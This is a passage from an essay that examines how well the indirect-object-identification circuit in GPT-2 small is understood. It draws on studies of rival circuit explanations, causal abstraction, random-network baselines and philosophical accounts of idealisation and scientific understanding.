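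The count also depends on the cut-off. At 95% instead of 90%, some of the five models need two heads and others need three. One model went from two to three and back during the second half of its training, while its accuracy stayed above 97%. A small change in the weights can move a set of heads across the cut-off without noticeably changing what the model does.

He and colleagues also used seven newer language models to work out how many interventions it takes to test such claims. Confirming that a small set of heads is sufficient took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, depending mainly on how far the set was above the cut-off. Ruling out every single head took about 1,000, and ruling out every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000. Checking that a circuit works is therefore much easier than checking that it has no smaller rival. A few prompts are not enough for either claim. When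 the researchers took the result from 100 prompts at face value, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time.

### Grouping features into supernodes

Explanations that use features instead of heads are also long. At a single layer of the standard model, the study of circuit size counted 1,612 autoencoder features that were active on IOI prompts at the positions that matter. It took 48 of them to account for half of the total estimated effect on the logit difference, and 343 to account for 90%.

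Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, deal with this by grouping features. Each graph traces the features that lead to a model's answer on one prompt. After a program prunes the graph, the researchers group features with related meanings by hand into labelled "supernodes". For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, one supernode might contain the features for Texas and another the features that promote the names of capitals.

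Wang and colleagues did much the same when they sorted 26 heads into seven classes. In both cases the grouping provides the overview and rests on a person's judgement that the grouped parts do the same job. A supernode may make its contents look more alike than they are, just as "backup name mover" covers eight heads that behave in four different ways. An attribution graph describes a single prompt, so it avoids averaging over prompts that the model handles differently but gives no general account of the task.

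### Small networks with thousands of explanations

A small circuit is not necessarily the only one that explains a behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

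They first listed every possible circuit in the network and ran each one by itself. Of these, 85 gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to interpret each of the 85 as a series of simple logical operations, such as AND and OR, and found 535.8 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.

One neuron can have two interpretations because a person has to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. It computes OR if the threshold between 0 and 1 is set at 0.3, and AND if it is set at 0.7. The network's weights do not favour either threshold, and the choice affects how one must interpret the neurons in the next layer.

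Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two procedures for computing XOR and searching for groups of neurons whose activations matched the steps. They tested each match by changing the neurons and checking whether the output changed as the procedure predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for both procedures.

As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four operations. In a larger network that classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits by searching only the last few layers.

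### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues accept that several of these explanations can serve equally well if the purpose is to predict or control a network. Physicists likewise use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Explanations at different levels of detail can also be compatible. The networks that Méloux and colleagues study are a harder case because the goal and the level of detail are fixed, yet the explanations still differ on which operations the network carries out, or where.

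The paper suggests that uniqueness may matter more for the sense of understanding. People prefer one coherent story and want a definite conclusion, so incompatible explanations leave them feeling that they have not understood. The paper proposes stricter criteria for anyone who thinks uniqueness is essential, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving a part out. Simplicity alone did not single out one explanation in its experiments, and the paper questions whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

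This point about psychology is plausible, but whether people feel they understand a network depends on which explanations they have seen. Someone who reads only one of the 45,543 interpretations of the XOR network could easily feel that they understand it, and would lose that feeling after reading another. Most readers of the IOI work have seen one explanation, so their sense of understanding is not evidence that it is the only one.

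### Maps that fit untrained models

Searching for groups of neurons that match a procedure is an example of *causal abstraction*. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm and looks for a map between its variables and the network's internal vectors. If changing a variable in the algorithm always gives the same answer as changing the matching part of the network, the researcher concludes that the network implements the algorithm.

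*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Under fairly mild assumptions, such a map exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the task. The assumptions include that the network's internal vectors are different for every input, and that for each possible output, every layer has some vector that would produce it. A sufficiently flexible map can then read off the input, work out what the algorithm would answer, and write in a vector that produces that answer.

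They tested this on IOI with the Pythia models, which have between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB (A and B, then A gives to B) or ABBA. It outputs B in the first case and A in the second. To test a map φ, they applied it to the vector *h* at a middle layer, replaced some of the resulting numbers with those from another prompt, and mapped back:

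*h* → φ(*h*) → φ(*h*) with part replaced → φ<sup>−1</sup>(the result)

When φ was a neural network, models of every size with random weights matched the algorithm's answers 100% of the time, though they could not do the task. After full training, the two smallest models matched the answers less closely.

The result depends on the flexibility of the map. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success during training roughly followed the model's own. The flexible maps also failed on names that had not appeared in their training prompts, which suggests that a map should have to work on new inputs to count as an explanation. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear maps but admit they cannot formally justify the preference.

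Méloux and colleagues describe an earlier dispute about such methods. Critics objected that an intervention can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders gave the pragmatic reply that the explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the model. That is a reasonable defence of the method as a tool, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know how the model works when nobody is manipulating it.

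*Parasite Features* (2026) argues that linear maps can also mislead. Suppose one neuron registers the gender of a sentence's subject, but no later part of the model reads it. Another direction controls whether the verb is singular or plural. A linear map can pick out a direction at 45° to both. If the gender neuron differs by *d* between two sentences, swapping the value along this direction moves the plural signal by *d*/2. If *d* is large enough, changing the subject's gender appears to change the verb's number, though the model has no such link.

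### Dead salmon and random baselines

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, since several of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. For example, parts of an untrained language model correlate with whether a film review is positive or negative.

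The paper recommends also running every method on a randomised network, to see whether the result on the trained one is stronger. It calls this "a low bar" because it catches only some errors. Several incompatible explanations may all fit a trained network much better than a random one. The paper separates two sources of this problem. One is underspecification, where the data are too weak to distinguish between explanations, and the remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. The other is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that would each be enough to produce the behaviour. Addressing this requires more targeted interventions on the network.

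Most of the 2022 results would probably clear the low bar. An untrained model has no consistent preference for the right name, so there is no behaviour for path patching to trace. The copy score is also far above chance. The name movers place the name among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, while a head with random matrices would do so about once in 10,000 tries, given a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

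The attention tests on random tokens are weaker in this respect. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 ranked among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token, but some heads would rank in the top three even in an untrained model. A high rank supports a label only if the head's score is also well above what random weights would give.

### How far the results carry over to named heads

Of these results, Sutter and colleagues' theorem least weakens the case for the IOI circuit. It concerns maps that can rearrange a model's vectors in any way. Wang and colleagues swapped the heads' own outputs between prompts without any map, so nothing in their method was flexible enough to solve the task for the model. The warning about linear maps applies more directly to autoencoder features, which are directions learned by a separate network. This is another reason to value the experiments in which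 Kissane and colleagues confirmed the role of "and" without their autoencoder.

The results on small networks are harder to dismiss, but they combine two kinds of rivalry. One is between circuits that contain different parts. GPT-2 small clearly has this kind, since the 13-head naive circuit matches the model's score better than the 26-head one, and Shi and colleagues could delete about a fifth of the connections with little effect. These rivals make it less certain which heads and connections belong in the circuit, but they mostly share their heads and support the same three-step explanation.

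The other kind of rivalry, between different interpretations of the same parts, would damage the summary itself. It is common in the XOR network partly because two inputs give only four cases, so each neuron's label has to fit at most four facts, apart from noise. The label "name mover" has to fit attention weights, patching effects and copying tests across many names, which leaves much less room for an alternative. The induction heads are closer to the XOR neurons in this respect, because researchers know where the heads attend but not how their output indicates a position.

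Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. Their own results suggest that GPT-2 small could have more explanations than their networks because it is far larger, or fewer because it has to predict all kinds of text with the same parts. Nobody can settle this by listing every circuit, since even 26 heads have too many subsets to test.

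Researchers can test particular rivals against each other by finding an intervention for which they predict different results. The algorithm that Sutter and colleagues used is a real rival to the three steps. It works out the order of the names and then outputs the first or the second, without removing anything. Both accounts give the right answer on every IOI prompt, but they predict different results for the 2022 experiment that separated the position signal from the token signal. The results show that GPT-2 small follows neither procedure exactly. Inverting the token signal halved the logit difference, which would not have happened if the model used only the order of the names. If the model simply removed the repeated name, changing the position signal would have had no effect, but inverting it made the model prefer the wrong name.

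## Whether a simplified and incomplete account can give understanding

The three steps are false if taken literally, and the longer account in terms of classes has gaps. Both could still give understanding, because scientists often explain things with models that are incomplete or false. Physics students, for example, learn how a pendulum swings from a model that ignores air resistance. Philosophers disagree about when such models are acceptable, and most of them were not considering language models.

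### Sketches and complete mechanisms

A mechanistic explanation describes a system's parts, what each part does, and how they work together to produce the behaviour. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, places such explanations on a scale from mechanism sketches to complete descriptions of everything relevant. A sketch has gaps, often covered by what he calls filler terms, such as "encode" and "inhibit", which name an activity without explaining how it happens.

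Accounts of the IOI circuit use both "inhibit" and "encode". Researchers have partly filled in "inhibit", since they know that the S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries. But saying that the induction heads "encode" a position is still mostly filler, because Kissane and colleagues found what the signal distinguishes but not how the heads' weights produce it. The account of the name movers has the fewest gaps. The MLPs don't even have a filler term, so a reader of the class diagram can't see that anything is missing.

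One objection is that Craver's scale seems to rank explanations higher simply for having more detail. GPT-2 small's 85 million weights would then be the best explanation, though nobody could survey them. Craver and David Kaplan argue in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that what is relevant depends on the contrast one wants to explain. For example, the parts that explain why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" may differ from those that explain why it predicts a name at all.

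The MLPs seem relevant even to the first question, because switching off eleven of them together made the model give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. A defender of the circuit could reply that the MLPs are only a background condition, just as people need oxygen to recognise faces but oxygen isn't part of the explanation of how they do it. To test this, a researcher could replace the MLPs' values with those from a prompt with the two names swapped. If the wrong name became more probable relative to the right one, the MLPs would be carrying information about which name is right, and so would be more than a background condition. Even without this test, the reply fails for the first MLP layer, because the copy score measures what a name mover does with a name after that layer has processed it.

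On this scale, the seven classes are a sketch with one nearly complete part, the copying of the name at the end.

### Leaving out detail on purpose

Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argued in 2013 that leaving out detail can improve an explanation when the behaviour depends mainly on how the parts are connected. One of their examples is a pattern that biologists find in many gene networks. Gene X switches on gene Z both directly and through gene Y, and Z needs both signals. A short burst from X is over before Y has built up, so Z responds only to lasting signals. Anyone can work this out from a diagram of the connections without knowing which genes are involved.

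The IOI class diagram is abstract in a similar way, because it treats all the heads in a class as doing the same job. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested this by swapping the weights of two heads and measuring how far the model's next-word probabilities moved. They swapped the weights that determine where a head attends (QK) separately from those that determine what it writes (OV), and averaged the two results:

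distance = ½ (√JSD<sub>QK</sub> + √JSD<sub>OV</sub>)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two sets of probabilities are. If *a* is a head's average distance from the rest of its own class and *b* its average distance from the nearest other class, then its score is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A score near 1 means the head is much more interchangeable with its own class than with any other, and a negative score means it fits another class better. The published classes averaged 0.21, while random groupings averaged −0.28. Haklay and colleagues used 18 heads in six classes, which matches the 2022 circuit without its backup heads.

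The classes are therefore much better than chance, but 0.21 is far from 1, so the heads in a class are only roughly interchangeable. Some of the advantage may also arise because heads in the same class tend to be in nearby layers, which could make them easier to swap whatever they do. The random groupings did not control for this.

A reader can also derive less from the IOI diagram than from the gene diagram. A reader can't tell from its seven boxes and arrows that the position signal matters more than the token signal, because that depends on the strength of the signals inside the boxes. The behaviour depends on these strengths and the diagram omits them, so Levy and Bechtel's defence covers only part of the diagram.

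### Useful falsehoods

"Remove the repeated name" is an idealisation rather than an abstraction, because it adds something false instead of just leaving something out. The model only weakens its attention to that name, and does so mostly based on the name's position.

Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that understanding does not have to consist of truths. The ideal gas model treats molecules as points that do not attract each other. No real gas is like this, but the model shows how pressure depends on volume and temperature in real gases. She calls such a model a felicitous falsehood. The second of the three steps could also be one, since it correctly shows that the answer depends on which name is repeated.

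Whether a falsehood is felicitous depends on the purpose, which is a problem because people can choose the purpose after seeing where the model succeeds. The three steps help someone predict the answer on ordinary prompts, but they are much less useful for prompts that repeat both names.

In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens sets the stricter condition that an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the thing being explained. Physicists can ignore collisions between molecules when they explain why a gas's pressure rises as its volume shrinks, because the result is the same with or without them.

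The backup heads directly contribute only about a fifth of the logit difference on ordinary prompts, so "Mary" would still be well ahead without them. An explanation of which name usually wins can therefore leave them out, unless it also needs to account for the size of the lead. Leaving them out is also risky for names such as Lisa and Katie, where the margin is so small that almost any head could determine the answer.

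The MLPs are a harder case. If the knockout of eleven layers is a fair test, they do make a difference, so omitting them fails Strevens's condition. The omission may not even count as an idealisation. A physicist who ignores air resistance knows roughly what it does and can add it back when it matters, but nobody can add the MLPs back to the three steps because nobody knows what most of them contribute.

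Collin Rice, another philosopher of science, argues against Strevens that scientists often cannot separate the distorted parts of a model from the parts that matter. This problem is serious in a transformer because every head after the first layer reads a vector that earlier MLPs have changed, so an account of the heads alone always depends partly on the MLPs.

In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), Henk de Regt holds that scientists find a theory intelligible when they can see its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. This is a good argument for surveyability. Someone who knows the seven classes can predict the results of several experiments. Even if a ranked list of 1,000 connections is more accurate, someone using it can predict almost nothing without a computer.

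But a wrong theory can pass this test, as the rule "repeat the second name" does. De Regt also requires an explanation to fit the evidence, which would exclude that rule once someone tested it on the Mary and John sentence. Intelligibility therefore adds something to the experimental evidence but cannot make up for a lack of it.

### When a simplification deceives

Researchers in explainable AI had a version of this dispute before anyone studied IOI. One popular method, LIME, explains a single decision by a complex model by fitting a simple linear model to it and showing which input features mattered most. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected that such explanations leave out too much for anyone to understand what the original model is doing. Will Fleisher replied in 2022 that these explanations are idealised models and can give understanding for the same reasons that idealised models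 in science do.

Emily Sullivan agrees that falsehood is not in itself the problem. In a 2024 paper on separating idealisation from deceptive explanation, she argues that researchers have to evaluate whether each distortion is a successful idealisation. Physics has long-standing habits that help with this. Textbook writers state when they are treating a surface as frictionless, and engineers know when they have to include friction.

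The 2022 paper does fairly well by this standard. It presents the three steps as a summary, lists the heads behind them, and explicitly leaves the MLPs to future work. The risk of deception arises later, when the steps are repeated without the list of heads or the caveat about the MLPs. Unlike "frictionless", which readers can recognize as an idealization, the word "remove" gives them no sign that it is the false part.

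Adding the caveats to the summary would make it more accurate, but readers would lose some of the overview that made the steps attractive. Caveats covering the MLPs, the backup heads, the negative heads, the two signals and the failures on particular names would be longer than the summary itself.

### Understanding the whole model

Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that methods like LIME fail for a different reason. Each method explains only a narrow aspect of one decision, and combining these explanations does not show how the system works as a whole. People need to know that to predict what a system will do with unfamiliar inputs.

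They illustrate this with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary testing had given no reason to expect this. Researchers then found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and made others like it easy to predict.

Kästner and Crook's main example is a group of neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The group spans five layers and has about 50,000 parameters, but the researchers who studied it could describe how it works in a few sentences. One of them then followed that description to set the weights of a new network by hand, and the new network's responses were very similar to the original's. Kästner and Crook count this as a severe test, meaning one that a false description would probably fail.

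They mention the IOI paper only in a footnote, as one of several studies that took up circuits as a unit of analysis. But the comparison with the curve detectors exposes a weakness in the original IOI evidence. Wang and colleagues ran their circuit by itself using GPT-2 small's own heads, which would behave the same way even if their descriptions were wrong. The 87% is therefore much stronger evidence for the list of heads than for the descriptions. A test like the one on the curve detectors would replace each head with one built from its description.

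That would be feasible for a name mover, which only has to copy what it attends to. It would be much harder for an induction head, because nobody could say exactly what the replacement should write. McDougall and colleagues came close to such a test when they restricted head 10.7 to copy suppression.

One objection to Kästner and Crook is that their own example, a curve detector, is only a small part of InceptionV1, just as IOI is only one small task. They reply that the same patterns recur within a model, which greatly reduces how much there is to learn. The evidence from GPT-2 is mixed. In GPT-2 medium, the IOI circuit shares most of its heads with the circuit for the coloured objects task, but in GPT-2 small it shares almost none with the circuit for comparing numbers.

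They also say that researchers do not have to explain a model down to its parameters, and that a fairly abstract description is sometimes enough, but they decline to give a general criterion for when it is. Their argument therefore supports accounts like the one based on the seven classes, but does not show whether this particular account is adequate.

### Matching the model at every step

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer explanatory faithfulness as a criterion. A researcher's explanation meets it to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer match the network's own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume that a trained network contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They attribute the narrower, behavioural kind of faithfulness to the IOI paper.

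Under this definition the three steps cannot be scored, because they give no values for any layer. The account in terms of classes does better, because it predicts where many of the heads attend and in which direction they push the answer. It does not predict the vectors those heads write, or anything about the MLPs.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a causal-mechanistic explanation runs from cause to effect "without any unexplained gaps". The IOI account has a gap at the MLPs and another where the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so it does not yet meet this standard. The standard seems too strict, since few explanations in biology would meet it either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the right level of precision depends on what a person wants the explanation for.

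The two claims are compatible because an explanation can lack detail without having gaps. "The boiler heats water, and a pump sends it to the radiators" is a crude explanation of central heating, but it skips no step. The three-step summary seems to have no gaps only because it omits the ones visible in the more detailed account. Those gaps are in what researchers know about GPT-2 small's mechanism, so the summary has them too.

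An explanation must do more than match every intermediate value, because otherwise the best explanation of GPT-2 small would be a copy of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that an explanation should compress what it explains, in a form that helps people understand. They point out that a zip file is also compressed, but reading one doesn't help anyone understand its contents. Faithfulness and brevity conflict, and the definition gives no rule for how much of one to give up for the other. The definition also requires that there be one ideal explanation to match, which is doubtful because small networks have many rival accounts.

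They acknowledge a further assumption, which they call explanatory optimism. The strong version is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of systems like these, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. The paper gives no arguments for either version and asks others to prove or refute them. IOI supports the weak version only slightly, because the 2022 team picked a task they expected to be able to explain.

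### Which parts to describe

Searching for one ideal explanation may be a mistake. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue against assuming that a network has a single true decomposition into parts. In biology, one explanation can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event while another explains the firing by how channels in the cell open and close, and neither level is more real than the other. They recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

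For IOI, this would mean using different parts for different questions. Someone asking what happens when head 8.10 fails needs the list of heads, while someone asking why the word "and" matters needs the features that Kissane and colleagues found. It would then be enough to show that the seven classes are useful parts of GPT-2 small, without showing that they are its true parts.

Williams and colleagues also warn that attention heads often fail to correspond neatly to functions. Haklay and colleagues found an example in head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, which earlier researchers had labelled a previous token head in the model's IOI circuit. On 150 pieces of ordinary text, the head attended most to the preceding token only 42% of the time. The label could still be useful on IOI prompts, but it would be a poor guide to what the head does elsewhere.

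An account of heads and an account of features can both be true, because they describe the model at different levels. It is harder to accept two accounts at the same level that contradict each other, such as one in which the model removes a name and another in which it works out the order of the names. People who defend a convenient explanation by saying that many explanations are valid should specify whether theirs is at a different level from the others or contradicts them.

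Williams and colleagues also suggest mapping edge cases and patterns of breakdown in detail, because odd behaviour can be a clue to the mechanism. This suggestion fits IOI well, since GPT-2 small's mistakes cluster around particular names and the seven classes of heads don't explain why. An account that explained this would pass a kind of test that has hardly been applied to the present one.

### Reciting the circuit without grasping it

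If understanding is an ability, then repeating an explanation is weak evidence of it. Haklay and colleagues found an example while testing whether language models can do interpretability research. They asked Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's 2025 model, what it knew about the IOI circuit. Without access to experiments or a search engine, it gave a fluent answer with headings, head numbers and a sentence about each class of head.

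The printed excerpt of the answer assigns heads to five classes in 18 entries, 16 of which match the 2022 list. Its name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads match the list exactly. Both mistakes are among the duplicate token heads. Head 1.4 is not on the list, and head 2.2 belongs with the previous token heads, where the answer also lists it.

The second mistake is more revealing. The two jobs require a head to attend to different words, so a reader who understood the jobs would hesitate to give both to the same head, while one who had only memorised the table could easily miss the conflict.

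The researchers then gave two systems built on Claude the results of experiments on each head and asked what the head did. Neither system fully reproduced the published roles, even though Claude could list most of them when asked directly. To test how much the systems relied on memory, the researchers mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy barely changed at moderate levels of noise but dropped substantially once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture. The systems were therefore using the evidence to some extent, not just memory.

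Not all of the mismatches are errors by the systems. The published labels served as the answer key, and head 2.6 in Pythia-160M shows that such labels can be doubtful. Still, a person who can list the seven classes may, like the systems, be able to repeat the account without being able to use it, and would be just as unlikely to notice.

### Partial understanding or complete circuits

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much understanding to aim for. Neel Nanda, whose list of open questions about IOI was an early sign of how partial the account was, now argues for a pragmatic approach. He thinks researchers should work on real models and judge their progress by empirical results, even if their understanding remains incomplete. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, arguing that such understanding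 makes it much easier to find out what is really going on.

The IOI research includes at least one clear success for the pragmatists. Researchers who knew only roughly what the inhibition heads do, and had no complete circuit, greatly raised GPT-2 medium's accuracy on the coloured objects task by adjusting four heads. But researchers with partial knowledge have little way to predict where it will fail, as the prompts that repeated both names showed.

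Gao asks for circuits that are necessary and sufficient to explain a behaviour, and would test them with causal scrubbing, or something better, allowing no loss of performance. In Variengien's scrubbing experiments, the IOI circuit kept at most half of the model's logit difference, which is far below this standard. The three name movers are not strictly necessary either, since the model performs almost as well without them.

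Gao concedes that all the current criteria have flaws and that the strongest ones give every existing technique a score of zero. Researchers therefore have to use weaker tests for now, and he thinks they make progress by moving to stronger ones. On this view, the circuit's failures are normal at this early stage, but they are also a reason not to say that GPT-2 small's behaviour is understood.

The ambitious aim appeals to anyone who cares about surveyability. As noted in a 2023 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online articles on interpretability, claims about a small enough circuit become questions of mathematical reasoning, which a person could check much as one checks a proof. Such claims cover far less than a model's overall behaviour, but the essay expresses the hope that researchers can break larger claims down into small ones. Claims about the IOI circuit cannot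 yet be checked like a proof, because the evidence for every link in it is still experimental.

The main objection to the ambitious aim is that a complete circuit may be too large for anyone to take in. One search of a version of GPT-2 small needed thousands of connections for a close match on IOI. Perhaps no circuit in that model is both complete and surveyable, in which case a person would have to choose between the two.

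Another option is to change the model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes training models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections and the circuits are easier to follow. These models are extremely expensive to train and run, and the researchers doubt that anyone will use the method directly for the most advanced systems. They hope instead to build a moderately sized model, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, that people can understand completely.

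That would be an achievement, but it would not by itself explain GPT-2 small. A person might learn exactly how a sparse model completes the Mary and John sentence, while the original model does it in a different and messier way. The researchers have preliminary results on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones, but the usefulness of this approach for IOI would depend largely on how closely the two models matched.
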